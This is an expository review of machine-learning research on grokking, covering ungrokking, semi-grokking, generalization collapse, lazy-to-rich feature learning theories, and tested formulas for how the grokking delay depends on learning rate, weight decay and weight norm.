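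Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting, but these networks saw nothing new. The theory also predicted that the strength of weight decay should make no difference to the final accuracy, which ordinary forgetting does not suggest. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits, but it doesn't change which one needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs.

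The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, so stronger weight decay gave the general solution little extra protection, although it usually helps networks to generalise. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and for most of them the threshold was again independent of weight decay.

Ungrokking counts as a forecast because the theory implied a new phenomenon, with a sharp threshold and an unexpected independence from weight decay. It was riskier than *Omnigrok*'s forecast of grokking on images, where measurements at fixed norms had already made late improvement likely. As usual, the prediction and the experiments were published together. Both came from a single team using one-layer transformers on small tables, so independent replications would strengthen the evidence considerably.

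### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the circuits should be about equally efficient. A network might then settle on one of them or on a mixture, and a mixture would produce a late rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking, but acknowledged that their theory doesn't strictly imply it. In the simulation, a mixture requires κ below 2, whereas a plain ReLU network with two or more layers would use only the more efficient circuit.

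The experiment was difficult because grokking takes much longer with less data, and because the critical dataset size varies between random seeds. They therefore trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, and one of the examples they show reached 83% test accuracy.

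Many other runs paused at a middling accuracy before improving further. In one, with 1,532 examples, accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that such networks keep finding more efficient circuits, and that many of the semi-grokked ones would have fully grokked with more training. Semi-grokking is therefore a weaker success for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory allowed for it but didn't require it, and the evidence is six runs that may only have paused.

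The two experiments also give different values for the critical size. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with fewer than half as many. If the critical size depended only on how efficient the two circuits are, the starting point shouldn't matter. In an appendix, Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

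*When Data Falls Short* reports similar evidence. Below the critical dataset size, networks trained from scratch failed to generalise, but networks that learned from the outputs of an already grokked network still grokked. This is compatible with the efficiency argument, since the grokked network's outputs carry more information than bare labels, but it shows that the threshold depends on more than the number of examples.

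### Weight decay and missing numbers

The largest gap in the theory is grokking without weight decay. Power and colleagues saw it in their division run, and Prieto and colleagues later got networks to grok without any regularisation by preventing rounding errors. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and speculate that something else, such as a built-in tendency of gradient descent towards certain solutions, favours the generalising circuit in the same way and adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why less weight decay means a longer delay, but they didn't test it.

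The theory also makes few quantitative predictions. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors said that the team's attempts at them "fell pretty flat". For example, the team had expected scores and weight norm to follow a power law in real networks, as they do in the simulation, but nearly all the evidence seemed to contradict this. The author said the measurements might be at fault, since networks trained on random labels may not memorise in the same way as networks that later grok.

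The theory also does not predict the critical size for a given task. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had calculated their 40% threshold without training a network, but only for a toy model that matched their assumptions.

### Scoring the rival theories

In the same discussion, a commenter asked which other theories could have made the same four predictions, since evidence favours a theory only if its rivals made the result less likely. The author replied by going through them, and said that some were partial theories that simply imply nothing about many questions. The verdicts were as follows:

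| Theory | Efficiency trends | Ungrokking | Semi-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning of representations | silent | contradicts | silent |
| Large starting weights | silent | silent | silent, or contradicts if little else matters |
| Slingshots | silent | silent | silent |
| Random walk that can leave a good solution | silent | implies it even on unchanged data | not scored |
| Random walk that stays at a good solution | silent | contradicts | contradicts |

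Nanda and colleagues had proposed a further theory, that networks grok because the general solution is simpler. The author counted it as an earlier version of their own theory.

The verdict on representations seems fair, although an author assessing rival theories is not neutral. In the spring model of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, embeddings that are already evenly spaced on a line satisfy every constraint, so removing some of the constraints does not make them move.

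The commenter objected that a theory should lose credit if it makes no prediction about a phenomenon closely related to grokking. The author largely agreed that it is useful to know when a theory makes no prediction. Such a gap can't refute a theory, but it does count against it in a comparison. Suppose someone who held such a theory thought ungrokking was 10% likely, while someone who held the efficiency theory thought it was 90% likely. Observing ungrokking should then shift the odds towards the efficiency theory by a factor of nine. That calculation applies only to competing theories, though. Slingshots could help some networks reach an efficient circuit, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

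Of the rival explanations in the table, only the random walk that can leave a good solution implied ungrokking. The author rejected it because it also implies that a grokked network will eventually stop generalising with no change in the data. The team had not seen this happen, despite often training networks for much longer than they took to grok.

### A collapse on unchanged data

Two years later, Prakash and Martin (2025) reported such a loss in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*. They repeated the *Omnigrok* experiment on handwritten digits without weight decay, but trained for 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They called this anti-grokking. With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly and then levelled off.

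Prakash and Martin note that the efficiency theory assumes weight decay, so it doesn't predict the collapse. The collapse therefore doesn't count against the original theory, but it is a problem for the proposed extension, in which some other effect favours the generalising circuit when there is no weight decay. That effect should have kept the network from abandoning a solution that generalised. A defender would have to explain why an effect strong enough to produce grokking didn't prevent the collapse.

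The follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), found a similar decline in a transformer learning addition mod 113. Average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. The abstract describes the collapses on both digits and addition as a return to chance, but chance is about 10% for digits and under 1% for addition. This decline could be a more serious problem for the efficiency theory, which implies that a network with enough data and some weight decay should keep its general solution. But the paper doesn't give the weight decay for this run, so the result can't settle whether it contradicts the theory.

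In one of the transformers, the main frequencies (6, 16 and 49) and their mirror images made up about 89% of the variation in the embeddings at the peak, but only 12% after the collapse. Yet the trigonometric pattern in the scores became much stronger, with nearly 48 times as much power at its main frequency. Ungrokking is supposed to move weight from the generalising circuit to the memorising one, but here the generalising signal grew and something else seems to have drowned it out.

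Prakash and Martin attribute the collapse to a few weights becoming enormous. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern, then look for eigenvalues far above the range expected from random noise. They call such an eigenvalue a correlation trap, and one huge weight can be enough to create it. Neither the digit networks nor the transformer had any traps when test accuracy peaked, but both had several after the collapse. The digit network with weight decay also developed traps, though fewer, and its accuracy barely fell, so a trap alone doesn't cause a collapse.

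Their other warning sign, based on an exponent α that describes how the large eigenvalues of a weight matrix tail off, did worse. In their underlying theory, α = 2 is ideal, and in 2025 they wrote that anti-grokking is "invariably heralded" by α falling below 2. In the transformer, the average α instead rose from 2.0 to 3.9. The later paper fits this rise after the fact, by treating it as a sign of a different kind of failure.

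Li and Sreedhar's small language models also lost their pronoun rule, even though the data stayed the same. By step 925, one model chose "she" after a girl's name 94% of the time, but by step 3,500 it almost never did. It still chose "he" correctly after boys' names. In the two runs where Li and Sreedhar could measure the model's preference reliably, it began to favour "he" over "she" within 100 steps of the drop in accuracy. They conclude that a stronger tendency to choose "he" displaced the rule, because "he" is more common in the text as a whole.

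This resembles a competition between circuits, but the winner was another general pattern instead of a memorised list, and Li and Sreedhar didn't measure the efficiency of either. It isn't a replication of ungrokking, where the training set shrinks. The loss was also more gradual when they weakened a different rule, the use of "an" before a vowel. They changed growing shares of the examples in the training text from "an" to "a":

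| Supporting examples per counterexample | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 23.4 | 96% |
| 0.92 | 67% |
| 0.47 | 49% |
| 0.32 | 29% |
| 0.11 | 13% |
| 0 | 0% |

The efficiency theory doesn't predict whether the decline should be sharp or gradual, because these edits turned evidence for the rule into evidence against it, whereas ungrokking removes evidence for the rule.

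## Grokking as a late switch to feature learning

From 2023 onwards, several groups argued that a grokking network starts in the lazy regime, where it fits its training examples using the features its random starting weights provide. Those features don't suit the task, so the network fails on new examples until it learns better features. On this account, the delay is the time the network takes to leave the lazy regime, and large starting weights cause grokking because they keep it there longer.

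### Fitting with the wrong features

In the lazy regime, everything a network learns depends on one function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

Here ∇f(x) lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output for input x. The kernel measures how far a small training step on x′ moves the output for x. If the kernel is zero, learning one example has no effect on the other. While the kernel stays fixed, the network predicts the output for a new example from its similarity to the training examples.

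For modular addition, the initial similarities don't help the network generalize. The inputs are arbitrary symbols, so in a very wide untrained network the similarity of two sums depends only on which symbols they share. The sums 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer but no symbol in common, so they are no more similar than 3 + 5 and 4 + 7. A large enough network can still fit every training example, because it has enough features to tell the sums apart, but it does badly on sums it hasn't seen.

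Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that every fixed kernel with this symmetry has the same problem. Shuffling the symbols makes no difference to an untrained network, so addition is as hard for it to learn as any shuffled version of the table. A fixed kernel would have to fit all those tables at once, but with n training examples it can only combine n fixed functions. Unless n is at least some constant fraction of the table, the kernel's average squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

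A network that learns features needs less data. They proved that roughly p^(5/3) of the p² table entries are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a two-layer network that separates right answers from wrong ones about as widely as its largest weight allows. For p = 113, that is about 2,600 of 12,769 entries, or about a fifth, and the share shrinks as p grows.

The kernel result has two gaps. It doesn't give the value of the constant fraction, so we can't use it to determine whether the 30% of the table that Nanda and colleagues used is too little for a kernel. It also covers only squared error, and a model can have a large squared error but still give the right answer its highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a matching proof for accuracy as an open problem.

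In their experiments with a two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but the networks took longer overall to generalise.

### Changing the output scale

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, had already proposed that grokking needs three conditions:

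- The network starts lazy. They controlled this with an output scale α, a number that multiplies the network's output. If α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly move.
- The initial kernel is a poor match for the task.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss falls along with training loss.

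Their main example is a two-layer network with D inputs, in which each hidden unit turns its input h into h + (ε/2)h². The target is the square of a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the linear part of each unit is useless. With D = 100 and ε = 1, however, the initial kernel's strength is 0.01 for linear functions and only 0.0002 for most quadratic ones. The network therefore starts by fitting linear functions, and its test loss rises. The loss falls after one or two thousand epochs, as the hidden weights line up with the target.

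Learning this target with the initial kernel takes on the order of D² examples, whereas a network that learns features needs on the order of D. Kumar and colleagues predicted grokking for dataset sizes between the two. In their test, a network never generalised from 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalised without a delay with 500. Grokking on arithmetic tables was already known to need an intermediate amount of data, so they independently derived a known pattern, although they tested it on a new task.

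They also trained a two-layer network on addition mod 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. A year before Golechha's experiment, this network grokked while its weight norm rose, which refuted the claim that the norm must fall. The delay before generalisation was modest. In a run of this kind, training accuracy became perfect at about 2,000 epochs and the network generalised at 3,000 to 4,000.

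If laziness causes the delay, changing α should change the delay even when the starting weights stay the same. It did in every setting tested. On handwritten digits, with the enlarged starting weights from *Omnigrok*, reducing α to 0.0001 eliminated the delay. In a transformer learning modular addition, the delay almost vanished at α = 0.15.

They also predicted that a lazier start would offset stronger weight decay. The transformer had a long delay with α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back. These results could reasonably count as forecasts, since they concern a new way of controlling grokking, but the theory and the tests appeared together.

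The experiments with α do less to separate laziness from weight norm than Kumar and colleagues suggest. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling α has the same effect on the output as multiplying every weight by about 1.41. A defender of the weight-norm explanation could therefore reply that a larger α only lowers the norm the network should have.

Another experiment avoids this objection by changing only the labels. Kumar and colleagues ranked patterns of labels by how closely they aligned with the initial kernel, then trained the same network on different patterns. The network generalised at once on the top-ranked pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. This is good evidence that a mismatch between kernel and task itself affects when and whether a network generalises. The theory implied the order of these outcomes, but Kumar and colleagues found by trial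 that the 70th pattern produced grokking.

Their evidence from a small network trained to imitate another is weaker. Its training and test losses fell together, and a delay appeared only with some cut-offs for counting an answer as "correct". By their own analysis, this kind of grokking can be an artefact of the cut-off.

They also found an exception, a transformer that departed from its linear approximation early but still grokked. It was trained with weight decay and an adaptive optimiser, as in most grokking studies. Mohamadi and colleagues' transformer stayed lazy until it had fitted its data, but they used plain gradient descent and almost no regularisation. The claim that grokking starts with a lazy phase is therefore well supported for simplified training but doubtful for the training most studies use. Kumar and colleagues call their mechanism "sufficient but not necessary".

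### A sharp switch, in either direction

Kumar and colleagues had no formula for when the switch happens. A month later, Lyu, Jin and colleagues derived one in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), for networks with large starting weights and a small weight decay λ. Their proof assumes that the network is smooth and homogeneous and that its output starts at zero. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c.

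Suppose the starting weights are A times some ordinary set of weights. Weight decay shrinks them exponentially, as in *Omnigrok*'s account, but barely changes their direction. While the weights are large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the network keeps behaving like its initial kernel. This stops being possible when the weights have shrunk to ordinary size, at

$$t \approx \frac{\log A}{\lambda}.$$

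Here t is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For very large A, the switch is sharp. Shortly before this time the network still matches the kernel's solution, and shortly after it, training has approached a solution that fits the data with small weights. (More precisely, the late solution meets the standard first-order conditions for the smallest norm or widest margin, which don't guarantee that it is the best one.)

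The formula is essentially the same as *Omnigrok*'s, so the timing has been derived independently. But Lyu and colleagues explain it differently. A homogeneous network can express the same classifiers at every norm, so limits on what it can express can't explain why some norms generalise better. The norm matters because it determines how far the weights must turn to fit the data.

In one experiment, a model had to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The initial kernel fits these training entries and fills nearly all the others with zeros. Solutions with small weights tend to make every row a multiple of the same row, as in a real multiplication table. The model fitted the training entries in about ten steps, but its test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula gives about 230,000 steps for these settings, a fair match for a result that is exact only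 in the limit of large A.

The theorem doesn't imply that the late solution generalises better, and Lyu and colleagues used this to produce the opposite of grokking. Their model gives each input k the weight u_k² − v_k², where u_k and v_k are trainable. The model spreads its weight over many inputs early in training and later concentrates it on a few.

The late solution is better suited to labels that depend on only three of 100,000 inputs. Standard bounds suggested that the early solution would need on the order of 300,000 examples to generalize, and the late one on the order of 100. With 256 examples, the model fitted its training data quickly, and its test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

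They then drew data from two groups separated by a wide gap in a random direction, so that nearly every input carried a little information. The early solution is the right kind for this task. With 32 training examples, the model first reached 100% test accuracy and then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. They named this misgrokking. Unlike ungrokking, it occurred without any change to the training set.

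Misgrokking is the clearest forecast from the feature-learning account, because Lyu and colleagues used their theory to work out which data should produce this new phenomenon. The forecast was fairly safe, since earlier work had established how such models behave early and late in training. In this theory weight decay drives the switch, so it can't explain the collapse that Prakash and Martin reported on handwritten digits without weight decay.

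Lyu and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition without weight decay, using steps so small that noise and instability played no part. The network did generalise, but the improvement ran from about 10^100 to 10^10,000 in their units of time, which they simulated by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell. With weight decay, the same kind of network needed about ten million ordinary steps. Boursier and colleagues also describe weight decay as triggering or speeding up the move from the lazy to the rich regime.

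### Phase transitions and stages

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) models grokking as a phase transition, like water freezing, using a theory in which the kernel adapts to the data. It studies networks learning modular addition and a cubic polynomial. After grokking, the network is in a state analogous to a mixture of ice and water, and its internal features differ sharply from those before the transition. The theory describes features that a fixed kernel can't produce, but the late jump in accuracy was already known.

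*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network gets stuck until noise from random batches frees it, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, the logarithm of the waiting time should be proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Deeper networks should wait longer, and networks should grok a task with several features to learn in up to as many stages as there are features.

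If the waiting-time formula holds for standard grokking tasks, doubling the batch size should lengthen the delay enormously, which is a risky prediction. But noise-driven escape, like the random-walk account, can't explain grokking in networks trained without batch noise, such as those studied by Kumar and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues.

Yuandong Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2026) divides grokking into stages instead. As Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, the network is lazy at first, then learns features independently, and finally learns features that interact. Tian also derives how feature emergence scales.

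### How leftover error changes the features

According to Pracher and colleagues, a network's features can change after it gets every training example right because weight decay prevents a perfect fit. Even when the right answer has the highest score, the scores can still differ from their targets, and this leftover error, the residual, keeps training going.

They first hold the kernel fixed. Suppose the labels contain a pattern of size y, and Λ is the kernel's strength for that pattern. In a two-layer network trained on squared error, the fraction of the pattern that remains unlearned settles at

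$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda},$$

where λ is the weight decay in suitably scaled units. With λ = 1, the network misses 2% of a pattern with strength 98 but half of a pattern with strength 2. The largest relative errors are therefore in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

They then let the kernel change. If σ is the residual, meaning the output minus the target, then

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = -a\sigma - 2\lambda\Lambda.$$

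The output falls short of the target, so σ is negative. If a is positive, the first term strengthens the features for this pattern, while weight decay weakens them through the second. The residual adjusts much faster than the features, so one can replace it with its settled value, which gives

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right).$$

Weight decay multiplies the whole expression because it both creates the residual and shrinks the features. With λ = 0.15 and ay = 1, the strength settles at about 0.86. If the labels don't contain a pattern, y is zero and the strength decays to zero.

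Finally, they assume that the network generalises when Λ passes some threshold. If many test examples become correct at about the same strength, smooth growth in the features gives a sudden jump in accuracy. The number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. This leads to four limits on grokking:

| What goes wrong | Cause | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|
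| The network only memorises | Training ends before Λ reaches the threshold | A minimum learning rate, roughly proportional to 1/λ |
| The features stay too weak | Λ stops growing below the threshold | A maximum weight decay |
| The network can't fit its data | The residual is too large | A roughly fixed maximum weight decay |
| Training becomes unstable | The steps are too large | A maximum learning rate |

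Close to the weight decay at which the features become too weak, growth slows down, so the minimum learning rate should turn sharply upwards.

The derivation assumes a homogeneous network trained with squared error, very small steps, the full training set and a weight penalty in the loss. Pracher and colleagues also follow a single pattern, ignore its interactions with others and treat *a* as constant. Most importantly, they assume that *a* is positive because this agrees with what they saw in trained networks. They therefore partly assume, rather than derive, the claim that leftover error strengthens useful features.

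### Testing the boundaries

To map the boundaries, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition mod 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates (η) and 90 weight decays (λ). All the networks started from the same weights and trained on the same 368 examples for 24,000 steps. The regions of memorising, grokking and failure were arranged as predicted. Among the networks that grokked, the time to reach 10% test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

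The map is weaker evidence for the theory than its size suggests, because the positions of the curves were fitted to the map itself. The curve between memorising and grokking has four adjustable constants, set using 53 points on the observed boundary. Where weight decay λ was weak, the learning rate at the observed boundary fell as about λ^(−1.17), while the fitted curve falls as λ^(−0.90). The maximum weight decay that allows strong enough features came from the same fit, and it equals the top of the range used for fitting.

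The fitted constants are also strange. They imply that Λ needs to grow by only about 0.03% to reach the threshold, and that it grows 25 times more slowly than the simple equation predicts. The map's general shape is derived, but these constants were fitted afterwards to place its exact boundaries. Pracher and colleagues reasonably say that the constants don't measure the features. This means the map tests how the timing depends on the two settings, but gives little support to the claim that growing features set the timing.

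They repeated the experiment with 1,890 transformers on a grid of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays, training each for 60,000 steps. Biases, layer normalisation, attention and residual connections (paths that carry signals around a layer) make a transformer non-homogeneous, so the derivation doesn't apply. Leftover error still contributes to changes in the kernel, but weight decay no longer has the simple effect that the equations describe. The boundary between memorising and grokking and the timing were still close to the predicted 1/λ. They had to measure the timing at 80% test accuracy, because transformers often reached 10% and then fell back.

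Measurements of the kernel give more direct evidence about feature learning. In a network learning addition mod 97, the wave-like patterns that the trigonometric solution uses grew clearer in the kernel between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already near its maximum for much of that time.

The theory also implies that strengthening the right features early should shorten the delay, even if this intervention stops long before the network generalises. Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair with the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, they pushed the kernel of one network in each pair towards that of a separately trained teacher. On average, these networks reached 50% test accuracy at about step 13,500, and the others at step 20,200.

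This experiment is their best candidate for a forecast, because it changes the proposed cause and the predicted effect appears long afterwards. But it doesn't favor their equations over other theories in which features matter. Almost any such theory would predict that copying the teacher's kernel helps, because the kernel contains information about which sums have related answers.

### What a change of features leaves unexplained

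Linear regression and Gaussian processes can grok although their features never change, so a late switch to feature learning can't explain every case. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that some fixed-feature models also have the same 1/(ηλ) timing. Researchers therefore can't infer from a delay or its timing that a network has learned new features, and have to measure the features directly.

A network can also leave the lazy regime and still have features that don't generalise. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which the kernels of image classifiers changed substantially before test performance improved.

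The account also explains the early failure better than the later success. Kumar and colleagues chose a target that their network could represent once its weights lined up, and Pracher and colleagues assume that the network generalises once it passes a threshold. Misgrokking shows that learned features can be better or worse than the initial ones, depending on how well the solutions that training favours match the task.

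Mohamadi and colleagues come closest to explaining grokking on modular addition, because they proved that small-weight solutions exist and generalise from part of the addition table. But they didn't prove that gradient descent finds such a solution after leaving the lazy regime. The evidence for that step comes from experiments, in which they added a small penalty on the largest weight to make this more likely.

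## Formulas for when grokking starts and how long it takes

Several theories imply that the grokking delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark derived this rule from shrinking weights, and Pracher and colleagues later derived it from growing features. A linear model gives the same rule in a few lines. In 2026 researchers began testing formulas for the delay, and for the model sizes at which it appears, on networks not used to set the constants.

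### Weights that the training data cannot reach

Take a model that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The right answer is always zero, and both weights start at 1. The training set has a single example, with inputs 1 and 0, so the training error depends only on the first weight. The learning rate is 0.1 and the weight decay is 0.001.

Fitting and weight decay together shrink the first weight by about 10% per step, and the squared training error drops below 0.01 after 22 steps. The second weight has no effect on the training example, so only weight decay shrinks it, by 0.01% per step. On a new example with inputs 0 and 1, the squared error takes about 23,000 steps to drop below 0.01.

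With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a weight that the training data cannot reach shrinks exponentially, as the whole norm does in *Omnigrok*'s account:

$$w(t) = w_0(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx w_0\,e^{-\eta\lambda t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c},$$

where w₀ is its starting size and w_c is the size at which the test error becomes acceptable. The starting size matters much less than the learning rate or the weight decay, because it enters only through a logarithm. Starting ten times larger would add another 23,000 steps here.

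The linear regression in which Miller and colleagues found grokking works in much the same way. Žunkovič and Ilievski derived delays for linear classifiers in 2022, and Beck and colleagues later studied logistic regression. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that neither analysis was a rigorous proof, and they supply one for linear models with fixed features, trained on noise-free labels from a linear rule. The proof requires enough examples, more features than examples, small weight decay and fairly large random starting weights. Under these conditions, the model fits its training data early, keeps a high test error for a time of order 1/(ηλ), and eventually generalises.

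In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For these settings, their bounds imply that the model fits its data within roughly 1,500 steps but takes at least 12,000 to generalise. The measured times changed with the settings much as the bounds did.

The earlier proofs by Lyu and colleagues and by Mohamadi and colleagues did not go this far. The linear case is easier because the training loss with a weight penalty has only one minimum. The law was already known, so the proof is an independent derivation. Xu and colleagues also found similar trends in a two-layer network with both layers trained, but the target was again zero, so weight decay moved the network directly toward the right answer.

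Many optimisers also use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one. A steady push then builds up to 1/(1 − β) times its original strength, or ten times for β = 0.9. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, worked out the consequences for linear models trained on squared error. If the weight penalty is part of the loss, momentum amplifies it too, and the delay is roughly

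$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

If the optimiser instead shrinks the weights directly, momentum doesn't amplify the shrinking, and the delay is about ten times longer for β = 0.9. Kim confirmed this difference in a synthetic linear model, where correct algebra would guarantee it. The test on modular addition was more informative, and there the delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

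Kim also distinguishes two kinds of weight change that leave the model's answers on the training data the same. One kind changes its answers to new examples, and the other changes no answers at all. Only the first kind matters for the delay, which is a reason to be wary of formulas that use the norm of all the weights.

### A delay without weight decay

A linear model can also grok without weight decay. Suppose that along some direction, new inputs have variance 1 but the training inputs have variance 0.001. If the model's weight in that direction is off by 3, this adds 9 to the squared error on new examples but only 0.009 on the training set. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent corrects only 0.01% of the remaining mistake per step. The test error takes about 34,000 steps to drop below 0.01, although the training error was below 0.01 from the start.

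Such weak directions are common when there are about as many features as examples. Levi and colleagues analysed this case in 2023, without weight decay. The same directions produce the double-descent peak by magnifying noise in the labels. Here the labels are clean, so the weak directions only slow learning.

This delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × small variance), so it doesn't depend on weight decay. The inverse-product law therefore can't cover all grokking, even in linear models.

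### Predicting the delay from the weight norm

Nobody can list in advance which weights of a transformer the training data fail to reach. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, use the squared norm of all the weights, V, and assume that the network generalises when V falls to a threshold V*. Weight decay alone would shrink V by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. They trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly, and found that V fell more slowly than this. Their formula corrects for the difference with a measured constant κ:

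$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{fit}}}{V^*},$$

where V_fit is the squared norm when the network first fits its data. For one-layer transformers, κ was about 0.24, so the squared norm fell at about a quarter of the expected rate.

For addition mod 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, V_fit was about 11,800 and the threshold was about 2,500. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.55, and dividing it by 2 × 0.24 × 0.001 gives an estimated delay of about 3,230 steps. In one set of runs with these settings, networks fitted their training data at around step 200 and generalised at around step 3,000. The observed delay was therefore about 2,800 steps, slightly shorter than the estimate.

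Truong and colleagues estimated both constants from ten runs at this learning rate and weight decay (κ was 0.252) and kept them fixed. They then applied the formula to 26 runs with other learning rates or weight decays, whose delays differed by a factor of up to 41. The average error was 17.7%. Delays vary by about 20% between networks that differ only in their random seed, so the formula could hardly have done much better.

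The formula passed this held-out test, but it can't make forecasts before training because it needs each run's norm at the moment of fitting. The test set also contained only runs that grokked, so the test provides no evidence about whether a network will grok at all.

The formula did worse on tables of other sizes. The average error was 9.5% for addition mod 89 but 69.5% for addition mod 53. The supposedly constant threshold also varied, from about 1,200 at mod 53 to 3,350 at mod 113. Including fully connected networks barely changed the overall error, but this is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because four of the ten runs that set the constants used networks of that type.

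### Testing the norm's contribution

Although the threshold varied, its ratio to the squared norm at fitting was fairly stable in one-layer transformers, at about 0.195. If that ratio were exactly constant, the formula would give a delay of about 3.4/(ηλ), regardless of the norms. The held-out runs were close to this rule. In all nine settings, the median step at which networks generalised, multiplied by the learning rate and the weight decay, was between 2.8 and 4.9. Most of the formula's success over the 41-fold range therefore comes from its 1/(ηλ) factor.

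An earlier experiment by the same team gives the norms even less support. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, published in March, used the ratio of the squared norm at fitting to the squared norm after grokking. If the law is right, multiplying the delay by the weight decay and dividing by the logarithm of that ratio should give the same number at every weight decay. The number fell from 625 to 434. Multiplying back by the average logarithms recovers the approximate values before the norm correction:

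| Weight decay | Delay × weight decay | After dividing by the log of the norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,210 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 1,260 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 1,070 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 990 | 434 |

The corrected number falls by 31% from top to bottom, while the uncorrected one falls by only 18%. Truong and colleagues present the corrected numbers as support for their formula, but they compare these numbers with the total time to generalise, which includes the time needed to fit the data.

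The norms were more useful when the team changed the size of the table but kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed. The average delay fell from 2,086 steps for addition mod 53 to 585 for addition mod 127. The formula predicted a much smaller fall, from 1,679 to 1,004.

The March experiments also cast doubt on the inverse product itself. The time to generalise multiplied by the learning rate should have stayed constant when the team lowered the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, but it rose from 1.68 to 10.04. In the May experiments, it stayed between about 3.0 and 3.6 over the same range. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 1, networks learning addition mod 97 took about 100,000 steps in March and 35,600 in May. The March runs trained on random batches from half the addition table, while the May runs trained on 40% of the table and used all of it at every step. A constant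 measured under one training procedure may therefore be useless under another.

### Freezing and shrinking the weights

Truong and colleagues also intervened at the moment when networks fitted their data. They trained three networks in each of four conditions, for up to 30,000 steps:

- With no intervention, all three grokked.
- With the norm held at its current value, none did.
- With weight decay switched off, none did.
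- With every weight multiplied by 0.9 once, all three grokked at about the usual time.

They conclude from the two failures that the norm has to shrink. The evidence is weak, because they held the norm at more than twice its threshold value. In Truong, Doan and colleagues' experiments, holding the norm 30% too high made the delay about seven times longer but didn't prevent grokking. At twice the usual value, a network might well grok long after step 30,000. Switching off weight decay also doesn't show that the norm is responsible, because weight decay drives grokking in several rival theories.

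The last condition is a better test of the formula. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 cuts the squared norm by 19%, which should have shortened the delay by about 420 steps, but the median delay rose by 80 steps. The 95% confidence interval runs from 353 steps shorter to 419 longer. This excludes the predicted change, but the interval is based on only three pairs of runs, so it is hardly decisive.

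Truong and colleagues explain this result by adding a second requirement, that the network's weights also turn away from the direction they had when it fitted the training data. Shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change their direction. In their standard setting, the networks that grokked had turned their weights by about 47 degrees when they generalised, while those that failed to grok turned them by only 10 to 13 degrees.

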